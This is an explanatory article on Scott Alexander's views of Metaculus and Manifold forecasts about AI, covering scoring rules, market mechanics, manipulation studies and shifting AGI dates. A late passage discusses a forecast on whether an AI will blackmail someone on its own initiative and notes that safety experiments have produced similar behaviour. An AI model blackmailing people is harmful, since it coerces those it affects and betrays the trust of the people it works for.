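# Scott Alexander on Metaculus and Manifold forecasts about AI

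## The two platforms and Alexander's case for trusting them

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog on science, politics, medicine and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021 he has run Mantic Monday, an irregular column on the blog about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds serve as forecasts. The column regularly covers AI questions, such as when AI will reach broadly human-level ability (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), whose model will lead, and whether an AI will blackmail someone without a human telling it to. Many of its forecasts come from two sites, Metaculus and Manifold. In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* post, Alexander wrote that he had started the column dreaming of "big legal prediction markets on important topics".

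He also helped fund one of the two sites. In December 2021 his grants programme gave $20,000 to James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen "for a new prediction market", according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*. Their project became Manifold, and *Manifold Markets*, a page in an online archive of the blog, quotes him calling the team an "ACX grant recipient" when he told readers that the site was open. Under the original plan, anyone could post a question, rule on its outcome with no appeal, and keep a small cut of the trading. Alexander noticed that this gave people a reason to rule fairly and build a reputation, but also a reason to cheat once they had one. "I honestly have no idea how this would play out," he wrote.

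### How each site arrives at a number

Metaculus users enter forecasts rather than bets. A forecast is a probability that something will happen or, for a "when" question, a probability curve over possible dates. The headline figure, called the Community Prediction, is the median of users' current forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. Metaculus illustrates this with three forecasters. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the figure is 70%. Cedar joins at 20%, and the figure drops to 60%, the middle forecast. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the figure with all three present would still have been 60%.

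Metaculus scores its users in a way that rewards honest forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the basic score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfect one earns 100. By the figures in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so earns 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an average of 28. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the expected score to 21. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when the best strategy is to report what you believe.

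In 2022 Alexander told his readers that Metaculus gave more weight to users with good records. That was true of the Metaculus Prediction, which was separate from the site's Community Prediction. Metaculus deprecated the weighted figure in November 2024, which probably reduced accuracy only slightly. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

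Manifold's forecasts are market prices. Users trade shares with play money called mana, written M$ in the early posts. A YES share pays M$1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't; a NO share does the reverse. If YES costs M$0.30, anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely expects to profit by buying YES, and anyone who thinks it is less likely expects to profit by buying NO, so the price serves as a forecast of 30%. Traders don't have to find each other because they deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, give the pricing rule for a market that opens at even odds. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the price of YES is n/(n + y), and every trade must keep the product y × n constant.

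Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so the price is 50%, and a trader spends M$10 on YES. The program turns the M$10 into ten new YES shares and ten new NO shares, which brings the pool to 110 of each. It then gives the trader YES shares until the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares is back at 10,000. The trader receives 19.09 shares, which leaves 90.91 YES and 110 NO in the pool, for a new price of 110/200.91, or about 55%. The trader has paid roughly M$0.52 a share, gains M$9.09 if the outcome is YES, and would pay more for the next share. In a pool ten times the size, the same M$10 would move the price only to about 50.5%.

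As a result, a Metaculus user who thinks the crowd is badly wrong can enter only one forecast, and making it more extreme has no effect past a certain point, while a Manifold trader can keep buying until the price looks right or they run out of mana. Alexander's main argument for trusting markets depends on traders being able to keep buying like this.

### Why an error should not last

Alexander made this argument in his "Prediction Market FAQ", which he published on Astral Codex Ten in December 2022. He claims that over a long period, a prediction market must be at least as good as the best known expert, "or you can get rich quick". His usual example of an expert is Nate Silver, the election forecaster. Suppose Silver gives the Democrats a 90% chance of winning, while a share that pays $1 if they win costs 30 cents. If Silver's record really is better than the market's, the share is worth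 90 cents on average, three times its price. But buying pushes the price up, and the share remains a profitable purchase until it reaches 90 cents, when the market price matches Silver's forecast.

Alexander raises the objection that an incentive to correct a mistake is not the same as a corrected mistake. He replies that the two are "kind of the same thing", because nobody finds $100 bills lying on the pavement when somebody else has already picked them up. He adds that he looks for mispricings on many sites and almost never finds one worth more than a few hundred dollars to him. The reply is persuasive for the stock exchange, where firms pay people to look for mispricings full time, but weaker for a site run on mana.

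By "accurate" Alexander means at least as accurate as any other source over the long run, so a market can meet that standard and still be far off if every expert is far off too. People can bet on Silver against the market only if he has a record they can compare with the market's. The evidence Alexander cites comes from fields where such records exist. It includes an analysis by Maxim Lott, which found markets about as accurate as Silver, and a 2007 survey by the economist Robin Hanson, in which markets matched or beat weather forecasters on orange juice, columnists on the Oscars and polls on elections. Alexander says he hasn't checked each of Hanson's claims. Oscars and elections recur and are settled on known dates, but AGI would arrive only once, so nobody has a record of predicting it.

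### Canonical as well as accurate

Alexander argues that a prediction market is useful even if it is no more accurate than an expert like Nate Silver, because people can't agree on which experts to trust. They dismiss forecasts from experts they think are biased or bought. He argues that a market price can be "canonical", meaning that people who distrust each other's experts can all accept it. He cares about this at least as much as about accuracy, and calls prediction markets a way out of the "crisis of trust".

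Part of Alexander's case is arbitrage, which means buying and selling the same thing at different prices for a sure profit. Imagine that the Republican Party runs a market giving the Democrats a 10% chance of winning the next election, and the Democratic Party runs one giving the Republicans 10%. Anyone can buy a Democratic share on the first and a Republican share on the second, pay 20 cents in all, and collect $1 whichever party wins. People would keep doing this until the two markets gave the same odds. This works only if both markets cover the same question, which is harder to arrange for AGI than for an election.

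The other part of Alexander's case concerns experts who disagree. He imagines a new virus that a Harvard epidemiologist gives a 70% chance of reaching the United States. A Yale epidemiologist says 90%, and a man in a tinfoil hat says 0% because the virus is a government plot. Knowing nothing more, Alexander would say 80%. If the market stood at 10%, he would conclude that traders had listened to the man in the tinfoil hat, and he would buy until the price reached 80%. If it stood at 70%, he wouldn't know what to do, because the traders might have good reason to prefer the Harvard professor. He says somebody has to choose between the experts anyway, and in a market people at least lose money for choosing badly. People who think the price is biased against their side can bet against it and take the other side's money. If they complain but won't bet, that suggests they are less sure than they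 claim.

In that last step, Alexander assumes that doubters will accept a price because they could have bet against it. He offers no evidence that they do, and he partly concedes the point, since he expects many of them to lose money before they change their minds.

The get-rich-quick argument fits Metaculus awkwardly because nobody there can get rich by correcting a forecast. Alexander groups scored forecasting with prediction markets, and says one could think of Metaculus as a version of a play-money market. But he also says markets are better than forecasting tournaments at providing a single canonical answer when someone might suspect the tournament of bias. A reader who trusts a Metaculus figure is therefore relying on the platform's scoring and track record, with only indirect support from the get-rich-quick argument.

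### The manipulation test

A forecast would not stay canonical for long if a rich or determined person could move it at will. Alexander's theoretical answer is again that traders can profit by correcting a false price, and the bigger the distortion, the bigger the profit. He also tested this on a Manifold market about whether Austin Chen, one of the site's founders, would face a felony charge. Nothing suggested that Chen would, and the price was 5%. Alexander spent M$200 to push it to 95%, and within an hour other traders had brought it back to 5%.

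If no charge came, those traders together stood to win the M$200 he had put in, worth about two dollars at the rate of M$100 to the dollar that Rasooly and Rozzi report for the end of 2023. The test does show that people were watching a minor market closely enough to correct a blatant error quickly for very little money. But it was one market, and close to the easiest possible case, because the price was wrong by 90 points and every trader could see in which direction.

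In February 2022, Manifold's largest market, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, stood at 36%, while other forecasting sites ranged from about 48% to 60%. Alexander spent some mana to correct the price, but it "snapped back to just as wrong as it was before", he reported in a passage preserved on the archive page *Manifold*. Russia invaded that same month, though one outcome can't prove that 36% was a bad forecast. Like the traders in the Chen market, those who reversed Alexander's correction moved the price back to where they thought it belonged. This behavior protects a price against manipulation, but it can block a correction just as effectively.

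Rasooly and Rozzi came much closer to a real test. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 817 Manifold markets, many about AI, and randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. The ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets had shrunk by only 25% after a week and 44% after 60 days, or 41% excluding markets that had settled by then, so traders did not always undo the changes. In the first week, the gap shrank by 33% in markets with more traders and 17% in those with fewer. A smaller follow-up, on Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, also found that the effects faded but did not disappear.

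Their explanation is that traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a market at 55% may assume that other people know something and move their own estimate towards that price. A jump from 5% to 95% on a founder's felony charge convinces nobody, whereas a move from 50% to 55% on an uncertain question seems to reflect new information. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very large pushes may fail for this reason, though they tried only small ones. If they are right, Alexander tested the kind of manipulation that is least likely to work. A nudge of a few points on an AI question, where no trader can be sure of the right price, would be harder to spot, and traders would earn less by reversing it.

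### The condition

In the FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that a market's accuracy relative to other sources approaches perfection only as the money to be made from correcting its price grows without limit. Errors can persist where there is little to gain, so he does not claim that every market meets his standard. On a small site called Futuur, he found traders only 75% sure that humans would not reach Mars by 2024, when he was about 100% sure. The market held around $100. To correct the price, he would have had to get around a ban on Americans, learn to use the site's cryptocurrency and tie up $100 for a year to earn about $33, so he left it alone. PredictIt, a political betting site, leaned slightly conservative for years. Alexander made a few hundred dollars from it every election, but the rules capped his bets at $850, and he estimated that removing the bias would take about $85,000.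 He couldn't find any big, obvious errors on Polymarket and Kalshi, where a trader could make $10,000 or more by correcting a price. Manifold pays in mana, and he accepted that "there's a limit to how much work people will do" for that.

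## How Alexander read Metaculus's AGI dates

In April 2022, Metaculus's community prediction for when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI fell to 2033 in one week, after drifting around the 2040s for about a year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. He also warned readers not to exaggerate it, because the prediction had been 2033 once before, in 2020.

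One of the two explanations he considered was that forecasters were reacting to new results. OpenAI had just shown DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Google had shown PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had suggested that labs were training their models inefficiently and could get better ones from the same computing power. Alexander didn't think any of this was bigger news than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, though he added that he was no expert. He found it "weird" that these results had halved the forecast time to AGI, from about twenty years to about ten, when he could think of four or five things as exciting in the past decade.

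The other explanation was an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's conclusions until one person's opinion looks like the independent judgment of many. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had published "MIRI Announces New Death With Dignity Strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. He wrote that he now expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percent. Alexander saw nothing new about timing in the post, but thought its emotional framing had affected people more strongly. He counted himself among the "kind of panicky", and said he didn't know whether panic could move a forecasting site.

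### News or mood

The fall needed less evidence than it seems to, because when forecasters are very unsure of a date, a modest change in their probabilities moves the median by years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 2042 implies a 32% chance of arrival by 2033, and a median of 2033 implies 50%. To go from 32% to 50%, a forecaster needs news that is about twice as likely if the system arrives by 2033 as if it arrives later. Three strong results in about two weeks could plausibly amount to that.

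Alexander's question of why earlier results hadn't done the same remains, but perhaps GPT-3 had. The date reached a low of 2032 in August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out, and then rose to 2047 by October 2021. One commenter suggested in 2022 that forecasters had been waiting for a GPT-4, lost confidence when none appeared, and took PaLM as its equivalent. This fits the dates, but the commenter was guessing at other people's reasons.

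Some forecasters gave their reasons a month later, after DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could handle both language and video games. In the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), David Johnston, who forecast on the question, wrote that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system, as Gato did. His forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026. Johnston was responding to the question's own tests, so a result could change his forecast a lot without being a major scientific advance. Alexander's comparison with DALL-E and GPT-3 doesn't account for this. But Johnston also said that he deferred somewhat to the community, which is how a cascade starts.

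Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, argued in the same comments that Metaculus's date should have come down earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. If he was right, the old dates were wrong and a sharp fall corrected them.

New arrivals may also have contributed to the April fall. The number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. If each forecaster named one date, and all 70 newcomers named dates earlier than the old median, the new median would be a date that only 38% of the original forecasters had matched or preceded with their own. The headline figure could therefore drop without any existing forecaster changing their mind. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would add to the effect. The count doesn't show whether the newcomers came because of PaLM or Yudkowsky.

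The date kept falling, and by July 2023 it stood at January 2026. If panic had caused most of the earlier fall, the date might have recovered as people calmed down. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, so the further fall doesn't prove that the April forecasters had good reasons. A cascade may still have contributed to the earlier fall, but the best direct testimony, Johnston's, suggests that the question's tests were the main cause.

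### What the questions measure

Metaculus has two questions that people quote as its AGI date. Alexander was writing about the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can do things like pass a Turing test (convince human judges that it is human), score well on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and play video games. Alexander told readers that meeting these requirements didn't mean matching humans in every way. The question's title once asked about the first "artificial general intelligence system", as Metaculus page addresses still show. This helps explain why people repeated its date as the date of AGI.

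The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened that August. Alexander quoted its tests in his prediction market FAQ on Astral Codex Ten. One system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio and the judges try hard to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent model car, from instructions that a person could read and with suitable robotic equipment;
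- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only its first answer to each problem counting.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on a test question or report its progress on the car, so a developer can't just combine four specialist programs. The Metaculus question can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The answer is the date when somebody first described the system publicly, which may be before the ruling.

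In the FAQ, Alexander addresses the complaint that "human-level AI" is too vague to bet on. A system might be far better than people at most tasks and far worse at a few, or it might look human-level in demonstrations while its makers refuse to let anyone test it. He replies that careful criteria mostly solve the problem. He concedes that someone must still decide which model cars are equivalent to the Ferrari, but says that with this much detail "people mostly stop worrying about this". Alternatively, he suggests letting a trusted person decide, for example with a market on whether Scott Alexander will consider some AI human-level by 2050. Traders then have to consider the risk that he will judge badly or dishonestly, but he thinks this risk may be small.

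The first reply addresses the complaint about vagueness, but not the objection from people who understand the tests and think a system could pass them without being what they mean by AGI. In 2022 readers raised this objection to the weaker question, whose tasks looked nearly solved and fell far short of automating all human work. Someone later opened a Manifold market on the same doubt about the stricter question, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, might still qualify, and promised to resolve the market by personal judgment once Metaculus had resolved its question. The market stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", but it had so few traders that this shows little more than that some people share the worry.

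The tests can also give dates that are too late. Johnston had feared that AI might become capable of all the weaker question's tasks long before anyone built a single system that could do them all. The date would then be late because of what developers chose to build. The stricter question's model car assembly task could also delay its date, since an AI could do most office work while robots still struggled with small parts.

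Other definitions produce very different dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that defined AGI as beating the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median was 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026, while Metaculus's stricter question stood at 2033 that June. The panel had different members, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but an AGI date quoted without the tests that define AGI leaves out a large part of the forecast.

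### Why a sensible forecast can drift

Alexander had earlier wondered why Metaculus forecasts so often drifted in one direction, since forecasters who can see where a figure is heading ought to move it there at once. Yudkowsky treated such drift as a sign of poor reasoning. Gregory Lewis answered both on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that rational forecasts often move predictably. In June 2022 Alexander linked to the reply from Astral Codex Ten and described its subject as "something I got wrong a few months ago".

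Lewis points out that a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A fall can still be more likely than a rise. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and thinks there is a 2% chance that decisive news will arrive this week and prove that it will happen. The forecast will rise to 100% if the news arrives and fall to about 18.4% if it doesn't. The average is still 20%, because 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 18.37 = 20. The forecast therefore has a 98% chance of falling this week, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Dropping it to zero now to get ahead of the drift would make it worse.

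Forecasts of dates can drift for a similar reason. A technology can't arrive in the past but may arrive very late, so the possible dates are lopsided. Small moves in one direction can then balance rare large moves in the other. Metaculus also reports a median date, and the averaging rule doesn't apply to medians.

The weakly general AI question between 2020 and 2022 looks a lot like slow drift followed by a jump, but the drift was too large. If forecasters think the yearly chance of success is constant, each month without a breakthrough should move the median one month later. Between August 2020 and October 2021, it moved fifteen years later. Either forecasters had decided that progress was much slower than they had thought, or different people were forecasting. Most of that increase then disappeared, mainly in a single week.

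So Lewis's argument doesn't justify the 2022 fall. It allows a sudden jump only when the news is strong enough to support one, and Alexander doubted that it was. The argument also doesn't rule out that the forecasters were updating too slowly, since people who are slow to absorb evidence produce steady drift too. Lewis proposed checking a forecaster's record over many settled questions, but nobody has such a record for AGI.

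### Where the dates went

The date for the stricter question fell much further than the date for the question Alexander wrote about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the stricter question's earlier median as 50 years away. The median was mid-2057 by the summer of 2022, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and October 2031 a year later. The date for the weaker question, which the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote, fell to January 2026 over the same period. Since then, each date has moved both earlier and later.

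| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| July 2022 | | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
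| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The weaker question's date slipped 29 months in the 35 months from July 2023 to June 2026. For most of that time, forecasters thought weakly general AI was about two years away. This time the drift is close to what a constant yearly chance of arrival would produce, so it doesn't by itself count against them. The stricter question's date is harder to defend on those grounds, because it slipped about three years between February 2025 and February 2026.

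According to FutureSearch, every individual forecaster on its list who revised an AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In June, the weaker Metaculus date was still later than it had been the previous October, and the stricter one hadn't come down from 2033. The weaker date then moved nearly ten months earlier, and the stricter one more than two years earlier. The crowd seems to have caught up late, a pattern Kokotajlo had complained about in 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. In hindsight, that makes the later dates of 2025 look like a mistake, though nobody can know how far off they were until a qualifying system arrives.

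The latest forecasts are still very uncertain. Forecasters put half of their probability for the weaker question between September 2026 and November 2029, and half for the stricter one between March 2028 and October 2036. But the 2033 date that startled Alexander in 2022 is now more than three years after the end of the weaker question's range.

### A bet with Marcus and a forecast of blackmail

By June 2022 Alexander was using Metaculus to judge an argument between other people. Elon Musk had said that AGI might arrive before 2029, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, offered to bet against it. On Astral Codex Ten Alexander joked that every discussion of AGI has to reinvent the definition. Marcus's version was that an AI would have to do at least three of five things:

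- read a novel and answer complicated questions about it;
- do the same with a film;
- work as a cook in a kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, put all five tasks on Metaculus. Alexander concluded from the forecasts that Musk would probably win, if he ever accepted, and that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking his place. But the bet was on any three of the five, and the chance of that also depends on whether the tasks tend to succeed or fail together. With a 60% chance on each task, an AI would have a 68% chance of managing at least three if the tasks were independent, but only 60% if they all succeeded or failed together.

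Alexander then turned to a Metaculus question about whether experts would say that all or most of the first AGI relied on deep learning, the method behind current AI. He wished he had cited it in his recent debate with Marcus, and he thought the forecast supported his view that deep learning was a major step towards AGI. Marcus had declined to give him a clear estimate because he doubted that anyone could quantify "most", a doubt Alexander called understandable. A forecast can't be canonical between two people when one of them rejects the terms of the question. Only two months earlier, Alexander had worried that Metaculus's AI forecasters came from an insular group, his own, but he didn't repeat that warning when their forecast favoured him.

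He was more guarded in January 2026 about a Metaculus question on whether an AI would blackmail someone. He explained on Astral Codex Ten that a scammer using AI wouldn't count, because the AI had to devise the plan and carry it out without human prompting or support. Safety researchers had seen something like this in artificial experiments, under exactly the right conditions. Forecasters seemed confident it would happen in real life within three years. "I don't understand what's going on here," he wrote, and he promised to check the forecast again after publicising it.

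It was probably the question of whether anyone would report, by the end of 2028, that an AI had successfully blackmailed someone for more than $1,000. Metaculus put the chance at 80% in both July and November 2025, so the high forecast wasn't a brief spike. Perhaps forecasters thought one reported case in three years was likely with so many AI systems in use, or they read the headline and missed the strict conditions. We can't tell from either figure whether Alexander's readers changed the forecast, since both date from before his post.

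Even a clear drop after January would have been hard to interpret. The earlier forecast might have been wrong because few people had looked at it carefully. But the new forecasters would have come from a post in which Alexander said the number made no sense to him, so they might also have been following his opinion.

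## Play money, thin trading and questions decades away

In early 2022, American rules made it almost impossible to run a real-money prediction market, so forecasting sites had to use other rewards, such as Metaculus's points and Manifold's mana. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2022), Alexander wrote that he used to be very skeptical of such rewards but that the two sites had softened his stance. He then looked at how each site's system could go wrong.

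### Randy and Susan

Alexander complained that Metaculus's points rewarded quantity. To encourage as many forecasts as possible, the site gave people points, on average, just for taking part. On a question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the forecast he showed would earn 58 points if Russia invaded and 32 if it didn't.

Alexander imagined two forecasters. Susan researches each question for an hour and is always right. Randy enters his gut feeling after ten seconds, so he answers 360 questions an hour. Alexander estimated that a perfect answer to the Ukraine question earns about 200 points and a lazy one about 50. Randy therefore earns 18,000 points an hour, 90 times Susan's 200.

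The example assumes an endless supply of questions as generous as the Ukraine one. Alexander admitted that Metaculus's leaderboard included many people he knew to be excellent forecasters, perhaps because nobody cared enough to copy Randy. But he thought the points had failed to give anyone a reputation. He had heard people boast about being superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusual accuracy) but never about their Metaculus scores, and no reader had ever asked for his.

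Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo had made the same complaint in 2021. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site became more useful as people made more forecasts, and that good answers still earned far more than bad ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, a user who only wants easy points does best by copying the current forecast, which doesn't change the headline figure. Alexander found this "a bit reassuring". But copying makes a forecast look more certain than it is, and it can slow changes in the median because people who disagree have to outweigh the copies.

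A Metaculus employee replied to the 2022 post in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. The employee wrote that tournaments used a different scoring system because they paid cash prizes, so anyone near the top had outperformed other forecasters. That was a good answer for tournaments, but it didn't apply to points earned elsewhere on the site.

In late 2023, Metaculus replaced points as its main score with two new scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. Its leaderboard adds up scores across questions, so Randy can still climb it, which Metaculus described as a virtue kept from the old system. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and its leaderboard uses an average, which gives Susan a chance. In testing, a plain average put people at the top who had been lucky on fewer than five questions, so Metaculus now fills in zeros for anyone who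 has forecast on fewer than 40. Someone who averages +20 on ten questions therefore ranks as if they had averaged +5.

Since March 2024, tournaments have ranked people by the sum of their Peer scores, so Randy loses points whenever his guess is worse than the crowd's. He could still do well by copying the crowd, which Metaculus tries to prevent by hiding the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions.

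### Dwayne Johnson for president

Randy's method doesn't work on Manifold, where traders win mana from each other. But Manifold gave Dwayne Johnson, a wrestler with no political experience who hadn't said he was running, a 9% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. Alexander called this price "inexcusably wrong" and thought it was wrong because mana is limited.

To correct the price, a trader had to buy NO shares at about M$0.91 each, so even the first share would earn less than 10% in total. A new user who spent their entire starting allowance of M$1,000 would push the price down to 2% and make M$35 after two and a half years, or about 1.4% a year. Until then, the user couldn't bet on anything else. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he also refused to spend any more of his limited mana on Manifold's Ukraine market, "thus fully explaining the wrongness".

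To fix this, he proposed lending every user M$10, interest-free, for use in one market only. He would bet his M$10 against Johnson and make about M$1 without giving up any other bet. He estimated that if all 200 or so Manifold users did the same, the price would fall to 1%. But later users would have much less reason to bet, since M$10 earns only about M$0.10 when the price is near 1%. Alexander also saw that people might immediately sell their shares and spend the loan on a question that would resolve sooner, and that some would end up owing mana they didn't have, though he didn't mind the debts.

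Manifold's team liked the idea but worried that people would use fake accounts to print money. In the same comments, they relayed a suggestion from Robin Hanson for three currencies: one for questions lasting less than a month, one for up to a year and one for anything longer. Users could spend the short-term currencies on longer questions but not the other way round, so they would have no reason to save long-term mana for quicker bets.

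Manifold later introduced a different kind of loan. Each day it lent traders 1% of their stakes without interest, as a comment on *Manifold should lean into the loans* explains. If the 1% applies to whatever a trader still has locked up, the trader gets back half of a stake after about ten weeks and 97% after a year. Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* points out that this reduces the cost of waiting but doesn't remove it. To remove it, Manifold would have to lend back the whole stake immediately.

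In a February 2024 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *Manifold Markets*, a trader who had run out of funds on other sites wrote that loans and daily handouts of mana mostly prevented this on Manifold. Yet a market on whether doctors would master head transplants within ten years still stood at 7%. Betting NO looked almost certain to win but would have earned less than 1% a year.

Manifold stopped making loans in 2024 and later brought them back. In January 2026, it added loans that cost 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year, which is far too expensive for a bet lasting decades (*New financial system*, 2026). Manifold also tried paying traders 5% a year on their open bets. This came closer to solving Alexander's problem, but users created fake markets to collect the interest, and Manifold withdrew it. The free daily loans remained, with a limit on each user's total borrowing.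 One trader who had hit the limit reported looking for an edge of at least 4% before betting, up from 1.8%. Traders still have a limited supply of mana to divide between long and short questions, as they did in 2022.

### Bets that are not forecasts

Some people bet for reasons other than profit. Alexander listed about six books he might review and opened a Manifold market on each, asking whether a review would get more than 125 likes. Only 44% of his reviews got that many, but every book's market gave a probability above 44%, even the one for a dry textbook on a famously incomprehensible form of psychoanalysis. He guessed that readers were buying YES to vote for the books they wanted him to review. Other traders could have profited by betting NO, but they would have had to lock up mana for a year, and Manifold would cancel the bets on any book he didn't review.

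Another explanation, offered by commenters, was that traders could raise the number of likes themselves. Anyone who had bet YES could click "like" on the review and ask friends to do the same. If enough people planned to do this, the high prices might have been good forecasts.

In a later Manifold market called "Whales vs. Minnows", traders were mainly betting on how much mana the site's richest users would spend. The market produced half of the top trader's profit at the time, so even a large profit on Manifold didn't necessarily show skill at forecasting the outside world. Manifold then started hiding such markets, and the leaderboard no longer counts profits from them.

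Someone who wants others to worry about AI can buy YES on a disaster, much as Alexander's readers voted for a book. Critics have complained that a few rich users keep some of Manifold's AI extinction markets at the level they want, even though they will almost certainly lose mana. Alexander's general answer is that other traders will take their money, but on a long question those traders may prefer to use their mana elsewhere.

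### AGI in 2050

The 9% price for Dwayne Johnson was obviously too high. One commenter pointed out that Alexander's fixes all relied on him knowing the right price, and asked how he could trust prices he had no way to check. AGI forecasts are among those he can't check, and they will take much longer to resolve.

In his FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that a trader who can earn 5% a year in the stock market has no reason to correct a 4% error in a market that settles in a year. He said this would be especially troublesome for a question like "will there be AGI in 2050?" He didn't work out how large an error could survive, but his 5% figure allows a rough estimate.

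Money in the stock market growing at 5% a year would increase 3.9-fold over the 28 years from the FAQ to 2050. If the true chance of AGI is 60%, a YES share will pay 60 cents on average, so it beats the stock market only if it costs less than about 15 cents. A NO share will pay 40 cents on average, so it has to cost less than about 10 cents, which means YES has to cost more than about 90. A trader who knows the true chance therefore has no reason to trade when YES costs between about 15 and 90 cents. With five years left, the range is still 47 to 69 cents.

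The calculation assumes that traders hold their shares until 2050, but a question about whether AGI will arrive by 2050 could settle much sooner. Suppose that AGI, if it arrives by then, would take ten years. YES would then be worth buying below about 37 cents. People who bet on NO still have to wait until 2050, so the price can stay too high for longer than it can stay too low.

Traders can also sell early. In his 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described someone who buys a share in a century-long climate question for 50 cents and sells it for 80 after ten years of warming. He thought this worked when evidence arrived gradually and failed when most of it came near the end, as with the winner of the 2100 election. News about AI arrives all the time, so early selling suits an AGI market fairly well. But the trader needs somebody willing to pay the higher price, and that buyer also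 faces a long wait.

Another remedy is for the site to invest everyone's stakes in an index fund until the question settles. Alexander doubted that this would be enough. At 5% a year, money grows to 131 times its original value in a century. A trader who also corrected a 5% error in the market would end up with 138 times their stake, but someone who found stocks that grew 6% a year would have 339 times. He added in the FAQ that the scheme seemed complicated and that he didn't expect it to work in practice.

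Manifold doesn't let users turn mana into cash, so its traders compare a bet with other bets on Manifold rather than with the stock market. Good traders can do extremely well on those other bets. Jake Gloudemans, who had won a Metaculus forecasting prize, turned 500 mana into 8,500 in three months while deliberately doing no research, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024). Traders doing that well have little reason to lock up mana until 2050. People who play for fun may care less about the wait, which helps Manifold a little.

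### When nobody can collect

Bets on human extinction have a worse problem. Anyone who buys YES either loses the bet or dies before collecting, so the price can stay low however great the danger is. Alexander thought a special mechanism might fix this in theory, but he preferred forecasting tournaments for extinction and other far-future questions. He suggested finding people who do well on questions that settle soon and giving their long-range forecasts more weight. He also mentioned Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters who have published estimates on risks that suit neither markets nor tournaments. He trusted them quite a lot, though less than a market or tournament that worked well.

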